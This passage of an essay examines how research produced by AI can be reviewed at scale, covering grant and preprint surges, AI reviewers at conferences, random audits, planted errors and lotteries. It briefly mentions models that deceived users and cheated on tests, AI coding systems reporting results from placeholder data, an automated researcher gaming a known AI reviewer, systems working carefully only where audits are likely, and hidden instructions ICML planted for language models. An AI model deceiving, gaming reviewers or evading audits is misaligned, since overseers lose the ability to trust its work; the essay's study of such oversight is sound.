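In another respect, the comparison is too optimistic. A funder that backs a bad project loses the money, and a large agency can accept hundreds of failures in return for a few great successes. In safety research, the worst mistake may matter more than the best discovery. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually recovers from bad judgment. Physicists widely believed in the ether, an invisible medium thought to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon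 it. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe and releases it, the harm may come before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith agrees that developers can repeat a failed training run but might not get a second attempt after a flawed safety case.

Developers do get some second attempts today. Leike describes models from early 2025 that deceived users and cheated on tests, and later versions from the same companies that behaved much better after fairly simple changes to their training. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on weaker systems, where the risks are low, but doubt that the methods will keep working beyond human level. The disagreement is partly about how much changes from one model to the next. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of its failures should resemble ones developers have already seen. After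 a large jump in capability, developers would rely much more on judgments they had never been able to check.

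## How can research be reviewed when AI produces it faster than people can read it?

AI models can review thousands of papers in a day, and computers can check some kinds of results directly. People still have to judge whether a result matters and how much to rely on it, but they can't read everything. They will usually learn more by checking a random sample closely and measuring what reviewers miss than by skimming every output. None of these methods reliably exposes a mistake that all the reviewers share.

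### More papers and proposals

NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding round and expected the January 2027 round to be substantially larger. To cope, it no longer gives applicants a written account of the panel's discussion, only a sentence on how much the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score.

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though October is a day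 longer than September and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap, but a limit per person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time moderators have rather than how much science people are doing. The cap is crude, since it treats careful and careless authors alike. But without any limit, moderators would have to spend less time on each paper.

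Conferences have the same problem. Submissions to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

### Why did European fellowship scores jump?

Reviewers for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships score proposals out of 100, and those below 70 are rejected. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that the share of proposals scoring below 70 fell from about 20% in earlier years to about 5% in the latest round. They attribute the drop to AI writing tools, which they argue have made a proposal's form a less reliable sign of its scientific substance.

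Scores also bunched near the top. The table compares European fellowships in five fields, using the European Commission's scores for 2019 and 2025 and the 2024 cut-offs from *MSCA* (2025), a Horizonte Europa presentation for Spanish applicants.

| Field | Scored 90 or more, 2019 | Scored 90 or more, 2025 | Funding cut-off, 2019 | Funding cut-off, 2024 | Funding cut-off, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
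| Physics | 18.5% | 51.5% | 91.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 |
| Life sciences | 22.9% | 48.8% | 92.6 | 94.2 | 96.8 |
| Chemistry | 22.3% | 44.5% | 92.4 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 20.1% | 38.0% | 93.0 | 94.2 | 96.4 |
| Economics | 17.3% | 22.8% | 91.6 | 92.0 | 95.0 |

More applicants now narrowly miss out. In physics in 2025, about 10% of proposals scored 97 or more, and another 30% fell short of 97 by up to five points. In 2019, 15% scored at least 91, which was close to that year's cut-off, and another 19% fell short of 91 by up to five points. In older data from the EU's Marie Curie programme, a typical reviewer's score differed from the proposal's average by about five points.

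Scores clearly rose, but the cause is unclear because the applicants changed too. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025) reports 64.6% more proposals than in 2024, about half of them from researchers based outside the EU. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* suggests that many came because the EU was recruiting abroad while the US was cutting science funding. If the newcomers were unusually strong, average scores would have risen even without AI.

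But new applicants can't explain the whole change. In 2024, 2,219 of 10,212 proposals scored below 70, or 22%. In 2025, going by the Commission's percentages, about 1,000 of 16,836 did, or 6%. If the number scoring below 70 had stayed the same and every additional proposal had passed, the share would have fallen only to 13%. So either far fewer people submitted weak proposals, or the kind of proposal that used to fail began to pass.

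That could be because AI improved the proposals or reviewers became more generous. The programme had to find reviewers for thousands of extra proposals, and new or overworked reviewers may score differently. Some reviewers may also have used AI. A rule change is a less likely explanation, since UKRO (2025), which advises British researchers on EU funding, told applicants that nothing significant had changed since the previous year.

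The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. ChatGPT came out in 2022, but Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, notes that the scores followed a steady pattern from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped. AI could still be the cause if many more applicants started using it in 2025 or if the tools had become much better at writing whole proposals. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon found that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, but they are more cautious than Bulla and Mikula about AI's role. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), they say it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" whether or how AI changed the volume and quality of applications.

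AI writing is a plausible main cause of the rise in fellowship scores, but a convincing test would need to measure AI use in each proposal. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study that estimated this from the text of federal proposals from two large US universities between 2021 and 2025. The same method could show whether fellowship scores rose most where applicants used AI most, but not whether the ideas improved along with the writing.

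### AI reviewers

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper that reached full review one AI-written review and at least two from people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and gave no scores.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest lead, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. The AI reviews were rated worse at keeping minor issues in proportion, and the most common criticism in written comments was poor judgment of novelty and importance. The survey measured opinions, not accuracy, and the respondents had chosen to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. Only 14%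 of the committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with an error inserted by a language model. The system found 64% of the errors, while the same kind of model given a single instruction to review the paper found 43%. It caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of the errors about the paper's significance. Language models both inserted the errors and judged whether a review had found them, so the test may leave out errors that models tend to overlook. However, the system dates from 2025, and newer models would probably catch more.

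Human reviewers can do much worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. That flaw may have been unusually hard to spot, so the result does not show how often reviewers catch flaws in general.

The false alarm rate of AI reviewers is harder to measure. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes SPOT, a benchmark of 83 real papers containing 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. SPOT counts any other criticism as a false alarm, but an expert found that one such criticism correctly identified a mistake in the units. A low precision score can therefore mean that the reviewer is careless or that the benchmark's list of errors is incomplete.

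Randomised trials have mostly tested AI as an assistant to human reviewers. In 2025, ICLR gave automated feedback to randomly chosen reviewers, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. Judges in a blind comparison preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that the comparison used 100 selected reviews whose writers had adopted much of the feedback.

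In a 2026 trial, ICML compared two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,686 to reviewers under the ban. Reviewers of the other 15,191 could be under either policy. Acceptance rates were nearly identical, at 27.0% for the first group and 26.5% for the second, and so were average scores.

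This is reassuring about small amounts of AI help, but it is little evidence of how well AI can judge papers. The ban also had a limited effect on what reviewers did. In a sample of reviews, a detector of AI-written text found signs of AI in about 41% of reviews for papers under the ban and 63% for the others. Equal average scores don't show that the reviews were equally accurate, because allowing AI could have made some reviews better and others worse without changing the average.

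AI reviewers are already useful for finding technical problems at a scale people can't match, but they are less suited to deciding which work is important. They also create a new risk when AI writes the research, because an automated researcher could revise a paper hundreds of times until a known AI reviewer approves it. A laboratory could reduce this risk by reserving some reviewers for the final check and giving the automated researcher no access to them.

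### Checks that work only on crisp tasks

Rerunning an experiment can catch claims that a reader of the paper alone would accept. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that in 16% of judgments about required steps in AstaBench, a set of research tests for AI systems, the paper appeared to meet the requirement but the code or other files contradicted it. In another benchmark, MLR-Bench, an AI coding system produced unverified results from synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten research tasks. Both results come from earlier models, so current rates may be lower.

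Code that runs can still give wrong answers. In a third benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, programs written by an older Claude model ran successfully in 92% of tasks but solved only 32%. A useful rerun therefore needs a correct result to compare with, or at least new data in which the claimed effect should reappear.

Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check. A researcher or AI system can write a proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones. The proof's length and author make no difference. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors AI systems already make, and a proof checker would reject these.

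People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose an AI system proves that a monitor blocks every command on a list of dangerous ones. The proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the list is complete or that the real monitor matches its mathematical description.

Both methods apply only to crisp tasks, or to the crisp parts of a larger question. Neither can determine, for example, whether the next model will be honest. The methods below also apply to fuzzy tasks, but their results are less certain because a person or an AI model has to decide what counts as a flaw.

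### When does a second reviewer help?

Suppose a laboratory's AI systems produce 1,000 research outputs, 50 of which have a serious flaw. A reviewer catches 60% of the flawed outputs but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The laboratory rejects everything the reviewer flags.

With one reviewer, 30 of the flawed outputs are caught and 20 get through. The reviewer also rejects 95 of the 950 sound outputs.

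A second, independent reviewer would miss 40% of the 20 flaws that the first one missed, so only eight would get through. But sound work would have to pass both reviews, and only 81% of it would (0.9 × 0.9), so the laboratory would lose about 181 sound outputs instead of 95.

If both reviewers have the same blind spots, the second misses the same 20 flaws as the first.

| Reviewers | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
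|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| One | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Two, independent | 8 | 181 | 1.0% |
| Two, same blind spots and same false alarms | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Two, same blind spots but independent false alarms | 20 | 181 | 2.5% |

In the last case, the second reviewer makes things slightly worse, because the laboratory throws away more sound work without catching any more flaws.

If the laboratory rejected an output only when both reviewers objected, it would reject fewer sound outputs but pass more flawed ones. With independent reviewers, it would reject only about ten sound outputs but pass 32 flawed ones. This rule might be sensible for exploratory ideas, which later experiments can correct, but not for evidence that a powerful model is safe.

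Reviewers who notice different things are more valuable than extra reviewers of the same kind. The AAAI survey suggests that people and AI models complement each other in this way. Among committee members, 47% agreed that an AI review had found a problem a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have noticed.

Reading everything also takes a lot of time. A grant review typically takes five hours. At that rate, one person would need about three years of full-time work to review 1,000 outputs once.

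### Auditing a random sample

The laboratory could have experts spend 20 hours on each of 100 randomly chosen outputs instead of having them read all 1,000 quickly. This would take 2,000 hours instead of 5,000 and leave time to rerun code and check the raw data.

An audit estimates how common flaws are but doesn't remove those outside the sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-produced outputs are flawed, and experts check a random sample of 100. If they catch every flawed output in the sample, they will find about five on average. Finding five would suggest that roughly 2–11% of all the outputs are flawed. That is enough to show that the system needs work, but about 45 flawed outputs would remain among the 900 that nobody checked.

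Random audits are worse at catching rare flaws. If one of the 1,000 outputs contains a disastrous mistake, a random audit of 100 has a 10% chance of including it. Even if the audit finds no flaws, up to about 3% of the outputs could plausibly be flawed. A laboratory should therefore audit every output on which an important decision depends, and randomly sample the rest. The sample should be unpredictable, so that a system can't learn to work carefully only on the outputs likely to be audited.

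An audit can also miss most violations. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers who were barred from using AI, telling any language model that read the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. Yet in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. One figure counts reviews and the other reviewers, but the test clearly found only a small part of the rule-breaking.

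### Planting errors

A laboratory can find out how much its reviewers miss by adding outputs with known flaws to the ones they review, without telling them which. Conference organisers and builders of AI benchmarks have done this with papers. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to funding proposals by altering features such as the funding and timeline in six applications to a UK research council.

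The catch rate on planted errors also makes it possible to estimate how many real flaws there are. In the earlier example, one reviewer flags 125 of the 1,000 outputs: 30 flawed ones and 95 sound ones. The laboratory doesn't know this split. But if planted errors show a catch rate of 60%, and outputs known to be sound show a false-alarm rate of 10%, it can work backwards:

share flawed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

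This gives (0.125 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 0.05, which is the correct 50 outputs.

The estimate is accurate only if the reviewer catches real flaws at the same rate as planted ones. If the real flaws are subtler and the reviewer catches just 30% of them, the same 125 flags would mean that (0.125 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 12.5%, of the outputs are flawed. The laboratory would think the reviewer had missed 20 flawed outputs when the true number was about 88.

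Planted errors work best on tasks where everyone can agree that something is wrong, such as a reversed sign or a leaked test answer. On less clear-cut tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. A laboratory could insert an unjustified claim that a result will hold for stronger models, but it can't plant a mistake that its own experts don't recognise as one. If reviewers catch the planted errors, that therefore shows they can catch the kinds of errors people already know about.

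### Reviewing the same work twice

A laboratory can measure how consistent its decisions are by sending some outputs to two separate groups of reviewers, as NeurIPS did with papers. If the groups often disagree, approval by one group is weak evidence of quality. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it also works for tasks without clear-cut ones.

Comparing the flaws that two reviewers find can also show how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

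estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

Suppose a closer look has removed the false alarms. In the example, two independent reviewers, A and B, would each find 30 of the 50 flaws. They would have 18 in common, because B finds 60% of the 30 that A found. The formula estimates the total number of flaws as 30 × 30 / 18, or 50. Together the reviewers have found 42, which leaves eight still to be found.

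Two reviewers with identical blind spots would find the same 30 flaws. The formula would then give a total of 30 × 30 / 30, or 30, and the laboratory would conclude that no flaws remained when there were still 20. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to see, so reviewers' findings usually overlap more than chance would predict. This makes the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

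### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

Reviewers may do better on several narrow questions than on one broad one. The AAAI system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages before writing a review. Its detection rate for errors inserted into papers was 21 percentage points higher than that of a model given a single instruction. At some stages the system could also run code and search the web, so splitting the task may not account for all of the improvement.

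Splitting up a review can also separate the parts of a vague question that have clear answers from the parts that need judgment. To judge a claim that a model is honest, one reviewer could check that the code used the stated data, another that the test questions had not leaked into the training data, and a third that the statistics were right. A computer could do much of this. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the test measures honesty, but they could give that question their full attention.

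The smaller answers then have to be combined, and errors can enter or accumulate when they are. If a conclusion depends on ten independent judgments, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. Combining them can also lose information. In the AAAI test, the stage devoted to significance found 53% of significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review.

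Bowkis and colleagues argue that current proposals for supervising advanced AI by breaking up hard tasks have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason, and they think this is a serious gap. One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. A laboratory could make the search for shared assumptions a separate task, but that task would be among the hardest to check.

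### Lots can choose projects but not certify results

Bulla and Mikula suggest that funders use lotteries when scores are bunched together. A lottery is reasonable when reviewers can't tell which proposals are better and a failed project wastes only time and money. It can also keep a laboratory from putting all its effort into whatever its reviewers currently favour.

Suppose each of several research directions has a 10% chance of a major success, and a laboratory can pursue six. If it chooses six versions of one fashionable idea, which succeed or fail together, it has a 10% chance of success. With six unrelated directions, the chance of at least one success is 47% (1 − 0.9^6). If the laboratory picks proposals at random and most are versions of the same idea, most of the winners will be too. To avoid this, it could group similar proposals first and then draw one from each group.

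AI writing also weakens lotteries that anyone can enter. Munger points out that turning a competition into a lottery gives applicants a reason to "buy as many tickets as possible". Rees says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that AI agents reduce the cost of producing one more application to zero. A funder that draws lots would therefore need to limit entries per person, much as arXiv limits submissions.

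Even a fair lottery can't show that a result is safe to rely on, because drawing an output at random doesn't make it more likely to be correct. In the earlier example, 20 of the 875 outputs accepted after one review (2.3%) were seriously flawed. If a developer drew 20 of the accepted outputs at random and made a safety decision that depended on all of them being right, there would be a 37% chance that at least one was seriously flawed.
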